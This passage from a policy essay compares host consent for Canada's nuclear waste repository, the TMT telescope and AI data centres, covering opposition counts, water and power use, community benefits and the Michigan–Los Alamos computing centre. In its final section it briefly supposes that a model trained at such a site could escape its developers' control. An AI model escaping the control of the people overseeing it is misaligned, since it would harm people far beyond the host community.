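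### A nuclear waste site that needed two hosts to agree

Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO), a non-profit funded by the nuclear industry, is the best-documented example of a developer that asked for consent before choosing a site. It plans to bury millions of bundles of used fuel in rooms deep underground, at a cost of C$26 billion. According to the local news site CollingwoodToday, the NWMO said it would need approval from both the municipality and the local First Nation.

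In 2010 the Township of Ignace, in north-western Ontario, formally expressed interest in Canada's planned repository for spent nuclear fuel, according to *Activities in the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation-Ignace area*, from the Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO). Ignace confirmed in July 2024 that it was willing to host the repository, and Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation voted yes later that year. NWMO's *The Nuclear Waste Management Organization selects site for Canada’s deep geological repository* (2024) announced them as the hosts on 28 November. The American Nuclear Society's *Canada lands on spent fuel repository site* puts the whole search at nearly 15 years.

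The organisation had a second area in reserve, the municipality of South Bruce in the south-west of the province. Residents there voted yes in an October 2024 referendum, but NWMO reported that the Saugeen Ojibway Nation was still considering the project when Wabigoon Lake gave its answer. Under its own rule, the organisation therefore could not choose South Bruce at that point. Many developers would have treated the referendum as local consent and gone ahead.

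This comes close to what the UN Expert Mechanism asks for, though the First Nation was not the first to be involved. The NWMO thanked the First Nation's members for 12 years of learning and engagement, which dates the start to around 2012, two years after the township had put the area forward. Wabigoon Lake was formally free to refuse, but it was under considerable pressure because only two areas remained by 2024. A refusal would have left the NWMO with one candidate area, where the First Nation had not given an answer.

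In a statement quoted by CollingwoodToday, the nation also said that the yes vote "does not signify approval of the project" and that the community would continue to explore it thoroughly. The NWMO describes the area as having "informed and willing hosts". Both descriptions can be accurate, but a nation that has agreed to the next stage can still refuse the repository.

Nobody knows yet whether this consent will produce a durable facility. APTN News' *Northern Ontario site selected for nuclear waste underground repository* reports that the regulatory process could take seven to ten years from the choice of site, so it may not end until the early 2030s. The repository has passed the stage where the TMT's backers ran into trouble over who had agreed to the site, but has not yet reached the stage where people blocked the TMT's trucks.

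### Approvals that did not last

American data centre developers have more often chosen a site before asking officials to rezone it. In Warrenton, Virginia, the town council approved a permit for an Amazon data centre by four votes to three in February 2023, against the advice of its planning commission. Opponents sued for public records and campaigned at the next election. Gutierrez reports that all four members who had voted for the project lost their seats in November 2024. The new council reversed the approval, and a court later ruled the permit illegal.

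In April 2024, the aldermen of Peculiar, Missouri, voted unanimously to approve a rezoning for a $1.5 billion data centre. Six months later, they also voted unanimously to remove data centres from the town's zoning code. Residents had objected to noise, falling property values, and a non-disclosure agreement between the city, the developer and an undisclosed company. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* reports that voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials who had supported a data centre, and that the new board cancelled the project a month later.

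Officials in these towns had the legal power to approve data centres, or thought they had, but they depended on voters who didn't accept the decision. Pressure from voters is the most direct way a lack of acceptance can shorten a project's life, but it works less well for a people who can be outvoted. Native Hawaiians could not have voted out the land board over the TMT, because the board is appointed and Native Hawaiians are a minority of the state's voters.

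Some developers came back with a different plan. DC Blox withdrew its proposal for a 195,000-square-foot data centre near Richmond, Virginia, in November 2024 and proposed one a third the size, farther from homes, three months later. The new plan addressed some of the objections, but it also used a part of the property that needed no rezoning, so the neighbours lost one of their chances to refuse it.

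The city of San Marcos, Texas, turned down a data centre in 2025. The developer revived the proposal with stricter limits on water use, but the council refused it again in February 2026, by five votes to two. Gutierrez writes that local people regard the aquifer and the spring-fed San Marcos River as sacred. Asking for consent earlier might have brought the same refusal, but sooner and at less expense.

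| Facility | When its hosts could first answer | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's nuclear waste repository | Before the choice of site, from 2010 | Both hosts willing in 2024; years of regulatory review ahead |
| Older Maunakea telescopes | Nobody asked Hawaiians for consent | Decades of operation |
| TMT | At permit hearings, after its backers chose the mountain | Two blockades; still not built |
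| Amazon, Warrenton | At permit hearings | Approval in 2023, reversal after the 2024 election |
| Data centre in Peculiar | At the rezoning stage | Approval and then a ban, both in 2024 |
| Data centre in San Marcos | At the rezoning stage | Refusals in 2025 and 2026 |
| Data centre in Saline | At the rezoning stage | Refusal, lawsuit, settlement, construction |

The table contains only one facility whose developer asked for consent early, and that facility hasn't been built yet. The table also mixes a First Nation's vote on its own territory, which is a people's consent, with a town council's vote on a rezoning, which is an ordinary act of local government. Researchers selected the cases of late requests in Virginia, Missouri and Texas because opponents had won, so these cases show how a project can fail after a late request, but not how often that happens.

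### How many data centres local opposition has stopped

Several organisations have tried to count failed projects. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, searches local news, government filings, petitions and social media for large projects that meet opposition. It calls a project "blocked" if officials deny a permit or the developer withdraws because of opposition, and "delayed" if the timetable slips while the developer is still seeking approval. Heatmap's *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash* uses the news outlet's own database and separates cancellations from projects that merely meet opposition. Gutierrez compiled a list for a climate-services company now called Relae, which has since published a new quarterly count. He included AI projects that failed because of opposition and left out those that failed for other reasons, such as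 trouble getting a grid connection.

| Who counted | Period | Projects | Announced value | What they counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | 48 | $156 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch | January to March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch | April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Heatmap | 2025 | 25 | not given | Cancelled |
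| Gutierrez | January 2024 to May 2026 | 46 | $137–172 billion | Cancelled, withdrawn or stalled |
| Relae | July to September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | Stopped |

Fortune reported the 2025 total, the first-quarter total comes from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reported the second-quarter total. Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026) reported Relae's figures. The comparable figure for the same quarter of 2025 was seven projects.

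Most of the disagreement comes from delays. Data Center Watch counts a project that waits six months for a second hearing, but Heatmap does not. Another firm, Sightline, had only nine cancellations in its database in February 2026 and found that most troubled projects were delayed rather than cancelled, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). More than a quarter of the 110 data centres due to open in 2025 were late for various reasons, so some of the delayed projects would probably have been late without opposition. Data Center Watch warns that blaming opposition alone "oversimplifies a complex landscape" of grid connections, regulation and changing markets.

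The counts also aren't independent, so reports of a surge from three organisations are not three separate confirmations. Gutierrez used Data Center Watch as a source and cites Heatmap for the rise in cancellations from six in 2024 to 25 in 2025. His totals have small inconsistencies. The two Heatmap figures and the "more than 20" he gives for early 2026 add up to over 50, but his list has 46 projects and his five categories of outcome add up to 47.

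Even so, a real rise seems very likely, since Relae and Heatmap each found a large increase using a fairly strict definition. Part of it must come from the building boom. Gizmodo raised this about Heatmap's figures and reported the researchers' reply that cancellations had quadrupled while data centres' electricity use grew by about 22%. But electricity use only covers data centres that are already running, so a better comparison is the number of new proposals, which may have grown much faster.

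Opposition looks less dramatic when compared with the number of projects planned. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* counts 3,146 American projects, worth about $3 trillion, due to start construction between 2026 and 2030. The 120 projects that Data Center Watch lists as blocked or delayed in the first half of 2026 equal about 4% of that number, and their $198 billion is nearly 7% of the value. However, TechSpot reports that the projects affected in the second quarter made up more than half of the large projects Data Center Watch had begun tracking in that period. The percentages differ because one list covers five years of construction and the other concentrates on large projects in the news. The risk for a typical large project probably lies between the two, but that range is too wide to be very helpful.

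Official refusals have also grown from about a third of the projects that ended to more than two-thirds, though the numbers are small. In Gutierrez's list, developers withdrew 20 projects, while local governments denied seven and banned three through zoning. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports Relae's third-quarter count, in which governments issued seven denials and four bans, and developers withdrew five projects. A formal refusal tends to last longer than a withdrawal. When Google withdrew a project in Indianapolis minutes before the decisive council vote, it could apply again after three months, whereas a denial would have meant waiting a year.

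### What the dispute costs

The billions in these counts are not losses. They are the announced value of projects, most of which the developers had not yet spent and could spend elsewhere. In Data Center Watch's first report, which covered the two years to March 2025, a single project by the developer Tract near Buckeye, Arizona, accounted for $14 billion of the $18 billion that opponents had blocked. Tract withdrew it in spring 2024. In August it announced a similar project elsewhere in the Buckeye area. Another project, the Digital Gateway in Virginia, made up more than half of the $46 billion in delays. (That report's total of $64 billion matches Relae's for the third quarter of 2026 only by coincidence.)

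A better measure of the cost would add up the money a developer can't recover, the extra cost of building later, and what governments and residents spend on the dispute. Nobody has published that total for the TMT, but some parts are known. The NSF panel found that the project had spent $700 million by 2024 and still had no telescope or agreed way to reach its site. Much of that paid for equipment that can be moved, such as mirrors, so the loss is smaller. Hawaiʻi spent $11 million on security in 2019. Kiaʻi also gave up months of work and family life, which aren't counted in any budget.

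The panel also put the telescope's total cost at $3.9 billion, well above both the original estimate and the figure in more recent press reports. Large telescopes often cost more than their planners expect, so without a similar telescope on an undisputed site for comparison, it is hard to say how much of the increase came from delays caused by the blockades.

### Did funding stop the TMT?

The Giant Magellan Telescope comes closest to that comparison. It has roughly the same purpose as the TMT and also sought NSF money, but there is no dispute over its site. In 2024 the panel expected neither telescope to begin observing before 2032. The TMT needed as much money from NSF as the Giant Magellan did, and the panel regarded that money as essential to both. A European telescope with a 39-metre mirror was already under construction in Chile and due to open in 2028.

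So a shortage of money was enough to hold back a giant telescope that faced no local opposition. If Native Hawaiians had welcomed the TMT in 2009, it might still be waiting for funds. But lack of money doesn't explain the delays in 2015 and 2019, when crews were ready to start and Hawaiian opponents stopped them. The dispute probably also made the funding problem worse, because NSF has to consider whether a project can use its site, and partners don't like to pay for a telescope that can't be built. Money seems to have become a second obstacle, serious enough to stop the project by itself, and consent would have removed only the opposition.

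### Why early requests might go with longer-lasting facilities

If researchers found that facilities last longer when developers ask for consent early, several things could explain it. People might accept a decision they helped to make. The developer might have changed the design in time to meet their objections. Or, by asking, the developer might only have learned which communities were already willing to host the facility.

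An invented example shows how much the choice of sites can affect the number of projects that disputes stop. Of 100 possible sites, 40 have welcoming hosts and 60 have hostile ones. If developers build on all of them without asking, disputes stop 4 projects at welcoming sites and 30 at hostile ones. If developers ask first, the hostile hosts refuse and only the 40 welcoming sites are built on.

| | Projects started | Stopped by disputes | Lasting facilities | Share that last |
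|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers don't ask | 100 | 34 | 66 | 66% |
| Developers ask first | 40 | 4 | 36 | 90% |

Asking for consent early raises the share of facilities that last from 66% to 90%, but the number of lasting facilities falls from 66 to 36. To get 66 lasting facilities, a developer who asks would have to approach about 183 communities. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a failed project costs and how easily the developer can find other sites. From the hosts' point of view, nobody should have built the 30 facilities that developers lose by asking.

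Seeking consent early may make the facilities that go ahead last longer, but it may also leave the industry with fewer than it wants, because communities can refuse permanently. The tribes that have closed their land to data centres did so before a developer had spent anything, and a study of only finished buildings would miss these refusals.

A study of Reddit posts gives some idea of what an early request for consent could change besides sorting. Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, had a language model classify 798 posts about data centres as for, against or neutral, and then grouped the opponents' arguments. About 43% concerned water, power and other resources, and 34% concerned secrecy and how developers and officials choose sites. Most of the rest were about politics and corporate accountability. An open, early process could answer the complaints about secrecy,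 but it could answer those about water only if the developer then used less water or built somewhere else.

The percentages are rough, because Reddit users aren't a sample of the people who live near data centres, and the study counted any post that reported the rejection of a data centre as opposition, even if its author had no opinion. They still suggest that procedure matters to many opponents, but that fixing it would not address the largest group of objections.

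### Why the existing evidence cannot settle the question

Gutierrez found that lack of transparency was a leading complaint in the seven disputes he studied closely, and he recommends that developers start talking to communities before they choose a site. The advice may be good, but his data can't show whether it works, because all 46 projects on his list were stopped or stalled. If developers also kept their plans secret for most of the data centres that opened without trouble, secrecy would not explain the failures. He says he makes no causal claims, which is hard to reconcile with the promise that early engagement reduces risk.

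The same problem affects a related claim by Carbon Direct, as Relae was then called, that benefits offered late "consistently fail" to reverse opposition. A list of blocked projects would leave out the ones where a late offer worked. Late offers don't always fail. In Saline the developer made its concessions only after the township had refused, and the data centre is being built, though the lawsuit may have mattered more than the concessions.

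Developers who ask early may also differ from the rest in ways that affect the outcome. Ignace volunteered, so the Canadian repository began with a town that was at least interested. The repository's developer could spend almost 15 years on the search because the fuel did not have to be moved soon. A company with a patient investor, a flexible design and a good offer risks less by asking early, and would probably have had less trouble anyway. These differences can also make asking early look less effective than it is. Cosmic Explorer's planners are asking early because disputes have hurt other observatories, and a developer who expects fierce opposition may ask early for the same reason. Its projects could then fail more often than those of a developer who never asked, even if asking helped.

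Tract's two projects near Buckeye had the same developer and were in the same area, but comparing them can't isolate the effect of early talks. Before announcing the second project, Tract talked to the authorities and won the mayor's support. It also moved the project to a site near the airport, where fewer people may have minded, so either the talks or the move could explain a difference in how the projects fared. The mayor's support also doesn't show that residents agreed.

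A lack of opposition is also a poor sign of acceptance. Gutierrez compared the areas within three miles of his 46 projects with the rest of the country. Only two ranked in the top fifth for low income, and only four in the top fifth for the share of people of colour. He concludes that the communities most exposed to environmental harm rarely win these disputes. That may be right, but he doesn't say how many data centres developers proposed in such places. He also used the median of several census areas around each site, which makes high scores less common because medians reach the extremes less often than single areas do. The one poor community among his seven detailed cases, Pittsylvania County in Virginia, won with help from a regional environmental law centre and a Harvard health study.

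If he is right, though, a developer who cared only about durability might do better to find places where people lack lawyers and build there without asking. The facility could run for decades, as the first telescopes on Maunakea did. A practical argument for consent that depends entirely on the developer's interests gives no reason to object to this. The argument from a people's right to govern its land does, because it applies whether or not anyone can block construction.

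### A comparison that would settle it

A convincing study would start with proposed sites, listed when developers shortlist them, rather than with completed buildings or failed projects. The list would include sites that developers later drop without telling anybody. For each site, researchers would record when the hosts first heard of the project, what they learned, and whether they could refuse. They would then compare early and late requests for consent among projects with similar size and land, equally secure funding and power, and hosts who had similar views at the start.

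Researchers would have to follow the projects for at least ten years and count early refusals, projects stopped by disputes, projects that ran out of money, and facilities still operating as separate outcomes. To measure acceptance, they would ask the hosts the same questions before the decision, after it, and once the facility was running. For an Indigenous people, they would also have to ask whether its own institutions had made the decision.

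Telescopes are too rare for a study comparing early and late requests for consent, but there may be enough data centres. Suppose disputes stop 30% of projects when developers ask late and 15% when they ask early. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of significance, researchers would need about 118 projects in each group. If the rates were only 4% and 2%, they would need more than 1,100 in each group, and the two groups together would include most of the projects now planned in the United States. The study's feasibility therefore depends on how often disputes stop projects, and existing counts leave that rate very uncertain.

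The remaining difficulty is that developers decide when to ask for consent. New laws could help, because some states are restricting secrecy about data centres, starting on different dates, while others are not. If disputes became less common in the states that forced earlier disclosure but not in neighbouring states, that would be good evidence that earlier information reduces disputes. It would not show the effect of consent, because none of these laws gives a host community the power to refuse.

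A willing developer could go further by running an experiment. If it had shortlisted 40 sites, it could randomly choose which communities to approach immediately and which to approach six months later, after its engineers had done more work. It would still approach every community before buying land, and each could refuse, so the experiment would not deprive anyone of consent. The results would show whether developers need to approach communities as early as advocates say. The developer would have to publish them even if they were embarrassing, and it would not learn whether earlier consent made facilities last longer until long after its competitors had finished building.

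## Who bears the costs and who gains: telescopes and AI data centres compared

A telescope takes up a few acres of a rare place and uses little else. An AI data centre can sit on fairly ordinary land, but it needs a lot of power and sometimes a lot of water. The table compares the TMT with a one-gigawatt AI campus, about the size of the largest that developers now propose.

| | TMT | One-gigawatt AI campus |
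|---|---|---|
| Land | About 5 acres near a sacred summit | 1,750 acres for Meta's campus in Alberta |
| Power | A few megawatts | 1,000 megawatts |
| Water | Little, and trucks bring it up | From almost none to billions of gallons a year |
| Noise | Little once built | Constant, from fans and cooling equipment |
| Air pollution | Little once built | Exhaust from gas plants and backup generators |
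| Permanent jobs | Probably 100 to 200 | A few hundred |
| Taxes and rent | Rent, now suspended, and an education fund | Perhaps tens of millions of dollars a year, less any exemptions |
| Lifetime | Several decades | About 30 years, with new computers every few years |
| Owner | Universities and national science bodies | Usually a technology company or a developer |
| Users | Astronomers, mostly elsewhere | An AI company and its customers, nearly all elsewhere |
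| Sites that would serve | A few mountains | Many places with land, power and fibre |

Meta is building its campus in Sturgeon County, north of Edmonton. The whole city draws about 1.4 gigawatts, according to *Meta to spend $13-billion to build AI data centre in Alberta* (Castaldo, 2026), so the campus will need more than two-thirds as much power as Edmonton.

A data centre's owner can reduce most of the local harm by spending money. It can buy quieter fans, pay for a neighbour's new well or choose a cooling system that uses hardly any water. Spending does much less to reduce the harm to kiaʻi, who object to any further building on Maunakea's summit.

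A promise to reduce harm protects people only as far as the limit that enforces it. The University of Michigan, which plans a computing centre with Los Alamos National Laboratory, estimates that the building will produce 40 to 50 decibels of noise, but it accepts limits of 61 decibels by day and 55 at night. Ten decibels is a tenfold difference in sound power, so a building that normally runs at 45 decibels could emit ten times as much sound power before exceeding the night limit.

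Air pollution spreads further than noise. Moms Clean Air Force, a campaign group, writes that AI-related air pollution may cause up to 1,300 premature deaths by 2030. Many of those who died would have lived near a power station rather than a data centre.

### Scarce sites and bargaining power

A host with something rare can demand a lot in return, provided it has the power to refuse. TIO turned down Spain's money, which suggests that Maunakea is worth a lot to the telescope's partners, although they gave the financing structure as the reason. If Hawaiians had a veto, they could bargain from a very strong position. Since they don't, the site's rarity mainly works against them, because it gives TIO a reason to keep trying after every setback.

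Data centre hosts are usually easier to replace than telescope hosts. A developer with 30 candidate sites can easily accept a refusal, but it can also tell each host that another is cheaper. Hosts can end up competing to offer tax breaks, and a people that wants a data centre may get poor terms.

The number of usable sites can shrink quickly, though. The University of Michigan needed a main transmission line, a water system with spare capacity, sewers, data lines and plenty of land. Its Ann Arbor campus did not qualify. The university's president and the director of Los Alamos told a congresswoman that by July 2026 only two sites were left, both in Ypsilanti Township (Grasso, 2026). An institution that wants to build within one county can therefore have almost as little choice of site as an astronomer who needs a mountain.

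Water may give some hosts more leverage. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a consultancy's projection that within five years water availability will matter even more than power in choosing sites. A town with spare water capacity and a grid connection could then choose among developers.

### How much electricity and water data centres use

Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than the year before, while global electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. They used 485 terawatt-hours in total (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). The central projection in the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* is that they will use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity demand.

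Water figures are much less certain, partly because data centres use water in two places. Some evaporate it on site to cool their computers, and power stations evaporate more to make the electricity. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres consumed 17.4 billion gallons directly in 2023 and another 211 billion through power generation. ITIF, a think tank that favours building more data centres, points out in *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026) that the second number includes evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs. Despite ITIF's position, the objection is reasonable, since a reservoir would lose much of that water anyway.

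Harvard researchers estimated the water footprint of 472 large American data centres at about 300 billion litres (79 billion gallons) a year. About three-quarters of that water went to generating electricity, according to the Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026). Both estimates imply that most of the water is consumed away from the data centre, often in a different watershed from that of the residents who attended the hearing.

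### A one-gigawatt campus, worked through

A campus that can draw one gigawatt and averages 80% of that over the year would use about 7 terawatt-hours of electricity (1 GW × 0.8 × 8,760 hours). That is roughly 1.4% of what all the world's data centres used in 2025.

How much water a data centre uses depends on how it is cooled. Han and colleagues collected 2024 figures for five of the largest American operators, which consumed between 0.10 and 1.36 litres of water on site for each kilowatt-hour their computers used. The two lower rows of this table apply those rates, assuming that the computers use ten-elevenths of the campus's electricity and the rest goes to cooling and other overheads.

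| Cooling method | Water consumed on site in a year | Water needed on the hottest day |
|---|---|---|
| Closed loop with dry coolers | Close to zero | Close to zero |
| Mostly dry, with evaporation in hot weather | About 170 million gallons | Possibly several million gallons |
| Mainly evaporative | About 2.3 billion gallons | About 5 to 23 million gallons |

The rates match the cooling methods only roughly, because each operator runs many buildings with different cooling. The last column worries water engineers most, since a utility has to build its pipes and treatment plants for the day of highest demand. Han and colleagues describe one data centre that recirculates its water and evaporates more only in extreme heat, but has still secured eight million gallons a day. In the most recent federal survey, from 2006, the average water system serving 100,000 to 500,000 people had less than four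 million gallons a day to spare.

Dry cooling avoids this but uses more electricity. Oracle (2026) says its closed-loop design brings a community's continuing water use for cooling to "effectively zero". In Han and colleagues' comparison of two Nevada sites run by the same company, the mostly dry-cooled one used 6 to 10% more electricity for the same computing. On the example campus, that would mean as much as 0.7 terawatt-hours more a year.

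Power stations would also consume about 3.3 billion gallons of water a year to supply this campus, at the average rate ITIF gives for American steam plants. At the rate for solar-heavy California, they would consume 0.9 billion. So a host can negotiate on-site use down to nothing while power stations still evaporate a larger amount from another community's river.

Data centres create few permanent jobs for their size. The Payne Institute expects a few hundred at a large site and says pay often starts at $80,000. Three hundred jobs with that starting pay would bring at least $24 million a year in wages to the area if the workers lived nearby.

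Local taxes vary so much that an invented example is more useful than an average. If the land and buildings are worth $5 billion and the local rate is 1%, the host collects $50 million a year, about twice the wages. With an 80% tax break, it collects $10 million. A host that gives up tax to attract jobs may therefore lose more than it gains. Some of the tax may also go to a higher level of government. Alberta charges large data centres a yearly levy of up to 2% of the value of their computers, according to the Government of Alberta's *AI data centres in Alberta*. On C$10 billion of computers, that is up to C$200 million a year, but the levy is provincial, so Sturgeon County would still depend on its own taxes.

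### Ownership and the Woodland Cree project

A host community that owns part of a project has a claim on its profits for as long as the project runs. The Woodland Cree First Nation in northern Alberta plans to buy a partly built gas plant on its traditional lands and add an AI data centre called Mihta Askiy. The Western Standard reports that Alberta's technology minister put the Indigenous ownership at 51%. In a comment titled *The start of a whole new era*, one member of the nation told federal reviewers that the reserve needed "one big or medium project to get the ball rolling".

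The nation owns most of Mihta Askiy Datacenter LP, a limited partnership, but may not control it. The Government of Alberta lists the plan as led by Cree Ative Datacenter Corp GP, which the developer, Sovereign Digital Infrastructure, wholly owns. "GP" presumably stands for general partner, the partner that normally runs a limited partnership. Unless the partnership agreement gives the nation a say in major decisions, the nation could have little influence over how much gas the business burns.

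The stake's value also depends on the project's debt. If the project earned $100 million a year after running costs but owed its lenders $90 million of that, 51% of the remainder would be $5.1 million, and in a bad year it would be nothing. The Payne Institute favours tribal ownership over simple leasing but admits that only a few Native nations could finance a large project alone. For a poorer people, a modest fixed rent plus a smaller share of the profits may be safer.

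The federal review of the Mihta Askiy data centre project took 64 days. On 17 April 2026, the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada decided that existing laws could deal with the likely harm and that no further federal assessment was necessary (*Government of Canada provides early decision on Mihta Askiy Data Center Project*, 2026). The developer still needs permits for the project's 650-megawatt gas plant, which it expects to run for 30 years.

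### Tariffs, payments and reserved computing

Special electricity tariffs protect a host's neighbours from paying for the new customer. In Alberta, data centres must pay for the transmission upgrades they need and, in a grid emergency, cut their use before households do. The province's website *Alberta's AI data centres* puts what Albertans pay towards these projects at $0. That figure is probably too low, because a tariff can assign the cost of a new line to one customer but can't easily stop a very large buyer from pushing up the price of gas or electricity for everyone else.

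Meta expects to finish building the campus in two to three years, but the 932-megawatt gas plant it is financing is not due to start until the second half of 2030, according to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Big tech picks Alberta for its first Canadian data centre*. If both dates hold, the campus will be ready at least a year before its plant. Until then, the campus will have to wait, open in stages or take power from somewhere else.

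TIO has paid $6.4 million in rent since it signed its sublease in 2015, UH News reports, and the money supports the care of the mountain. It has also put $5.5 million into the THINK Fund for education. These direct payments total $11.9 million, or about 0.4% of the telescope's estimated $3 billion cost. Hawaiʻi spent nearly as much as TIO's total payments on security at the mountain in 2019. TIO has, however, made these payments even though its telescope has not been built.

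The University of Michigan has offered the Ypsilanti area $5 million over five years, about 0.4% of the data centre project's $1.25 billion cost. The state has granted the project $100 million, 20 times what the university is offering the area. The title of Allnutt (2026) gives local officials' answer: *‘We don't want your community benefits’*.

A host could also ask for a share of the computing. The University of Hawaiʻi receives part of the observing time on Maunakea's telescopes. This helped it build a strong astronomy programme, but it is of little use to Hawaiians who aren't astronomers. Similarly, a tribal college or hospital might use reserved computing well, but most residents would get more from cash. Chips also age quickly, so a promise of particular machines would lose value every year. A better contract would promise a fixed share of whatever the owner has installed and let the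 host sell what it can't use.

| Project | Promised | Delivered by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TMT | Jobs, rent and money for education | $11.9 million in rent and education funding |
| Woodland Cree | 51% ownership, training, and power by mid-2027 | Federal review finished, and two large turbines secured |
| Meta in Alberta | C$13 billion of investment, its own gas plant and a levy | Construction under way |
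| Michigan and Los Alamos | $5 million, 300 construction jobs and more than 200 research jobs | Land bought, with construction due in late 2027 |

Almost all the benefits on the data centre side are still promises, and some are less local than they sound. Steven Ceccio, who leads the Michigan project, told the Ann Arbor Observer that researchers don't need to be near the computers to use them. Most of the 200 research jobs could therefore go to Ann Arbor, while Ypsilanti Township gets the building and the 30 to 50 technical jobs.

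### What the host is agreeing to

The power plants and power lines that serve a data centre may be near a different community from the one that hosts the computers, and each community can agree only to what happens on its own land. Some effects also reach people who host none of this infrastructure. Julia Aka Wille, an Inuk from Greenland, told Mongabay that her homeland has no data centres, but that the energy used by data centres elsewhere adds to the warming that is melting its ice.

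The dispute in Michigan is partly about a harder question, whether a host should also have a say in what the computers do. The University of Michigan wants to build a centre with Los Alamos, the federal laboratory in New Mexico that designed the first atomic bomb. Its capacity would be 50 megawatts at first and 100 later, which is small compared with Meta's campus. The university insists that it is a research centre and not a data centre, but the distinction makes little difference to the neighbours. *Michigan community vows to fight back against billion dollar "data center"* (Giella, 2026) reports that the centre could use up to 650,000 gallons of water a day at full size.

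The university's regents approved the purchase of 20 acres on Textile Road in October 2024, two months before the public heard about the project. They approved another 124 acres in June 2025. The university finished buying that land in March 2026, while it was officially still comparing sites, and chose Textile Road in August. It pays no property tax. It also doesn't have to follow local zoning, so in *Data Center Information* Ypsilanti Township can promise residents only that it will use "every available tool" to resist.

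In February 2026 the township's leaders asked the regents to use Willow Run, a former bomber factory site, instead. But on 31 March the township board voted unanimously against a Los Alamos facility anywhere in the township, according to The Sun Times News' *Ypsilanti Township Plans More Action Against Proposed Los Alamos Facility* (2026). The university says Willow Run failed because of contamination, property problems and a lack of local government support. If so, the township's wider refusal helped rule out the site its leaders had asked for in February.

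One local body, the area's water utility, had some leverage. In April it unanimously passed a resolution proposing a 12-month moratorium on water and sewer service to new data centres, according to WSWS's *Ypsilanti utility board halts University of Michigan nuclear weapons data center* (2026), an article on a socialist news site that opposes the project. The moratorium would expire months before construction starts. The university has also moved away from its original plan for evaporative cooling and is considering a closed loop, which would please residents but weaken the utility's leverage, since the data centre would need less of its water.

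The United Tribes of Michigan passed a resolution in October about burial sites in the area and asked to take part in consultations. The university replied that a preliminary search had found no evidence of artefacts on the site. In November the regents voted seven to one to approve $785 million for construction. The dissenter, Paul Brown, had earlier said that the university was forcing the project on residents in a way that looked like "environmental racism".

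### Consent to what the computers do

Joy Rohde, a historian at the university, found in *What happens when universities partner with weapons labs?* (2026) that about 85% of the centre's floor space would go to Los Alamos. The laboratory's deputy director reportedly said at an open house that nuclear weapons research would be a big part of its mission, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Proposed UMich data center would support Los Alamos nuclear weapons research* (2026). A Los Alamos job advertisement for an engineer, quoted by the Ann Arbor Observer, describes AI tools that "accelerate weapons design".

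The university says nobody will make or store weapons at its proposed computing centre, and nobody has offered serious evidence otherwise. In Epperson (2026), *U-M’s proposed computing center draws concerns over role in nuclear weapons modernization*, Ceccio defends the research as part of "a continuum of activities" that improves national security. The physicists Dylan Spaulding and Stewart Prager told Epperson that maintaining old weapons is quite different from designing new ones, and that the government's programme has moved towards design.

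Residents object to both the building and its purpose. Congresswoman Debbie Dingell sent the partners 21 questions from her constituents (Dingell, 2026). The first six were about weapons and defence, and the rest covered subjects including water, noise, power, the choice of site and the project's lack of transparency. At a town hall in September, speakers raised concerns about property values, Native American remains and Los Alamos. *UM town hall panel faces angry, jeering crowd* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that one resident asked whether anyone on the panel could stop the project and was told no.

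One way to separate these objections is to ask whether moving the building 100 miles away would resolve them. That would satisfy someone who worries about fans, but not Nathan Kim, a graduate student organiser who told Epperson that the centre "should not be built anywhere", or the Ypsilanti city councilmember who told 404 Media that the most troubling thing was the continuing modernisation of nuclear weapons. Both would still object if a different township consented.

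There is a good case for letting hosts consider what a data centre will be used for. A people that governs its land may refuse for reasons of conscience, just as a landlord may decline to rent to an arms company. The use can also affect the host directly. The township says the centre would make it a target for foreign enemies, though Prager and Spaulding think that unlikely.

A host can't really give informed consent to work it is not allowed to know about. Rohde reports that university officials admit they will probably not know what Los Alamos runs on its machines. If the university can't find out what happens in a building it owns, a township can't either. Commercial AI data centres have a milder version of this problem, because the same chips can train a medical model and later something quite different. A host could still limit the type of user, ban named purposes such as weapons work,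 and require a new agreement if the tenant changes. To enforce the ban, it would need an inspector with access, but a laboratory doing classified work would not accept an inspector the host chose.

Even a data centre's tenant can be uncertain. The University of Michigan is counting on $300 million from Los Alamos, but a spokesperson for the laboratory told Giella that the classified centre is not in the relevant federal agency's budget plans for future years. If the money never comes, the university may need to find another user for a very large building.

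### People elsewhere, and refusal as a way to slow AI

If a host knows exactly what a training cluster will do and willingly agrees to it, its consent covers the noise and the use of its water and land, because those are its own to accept. The host can't consent on behalf of people elsewhere to the risk that the resulting model helps someone carry out a cyberattack in another country, or that its developers lose control of it.

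The host is also a poor judge of such risks, because it gets paid and outsiders don't. Suppose a community of 10,000 people would share $50 million a year, or $5,000 each, and the model trained there would impose an expected harm of one cent a year on each of the world's eight billion people, or $80 million in total. The community's share of that harm would be $100 a year. It would gain almost the full $50 million by agreeing, though the world as a whole would lose $30 million.

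The same reasoning applies to benefits. If the model made everyone on Earth one cent better off, a community that refused it because of fan noise would be ignoring $80 million in gains to other people. Local consent is a bad way to weigh effects, whether harmful or beneficial, that are felt mostly elsewhere.

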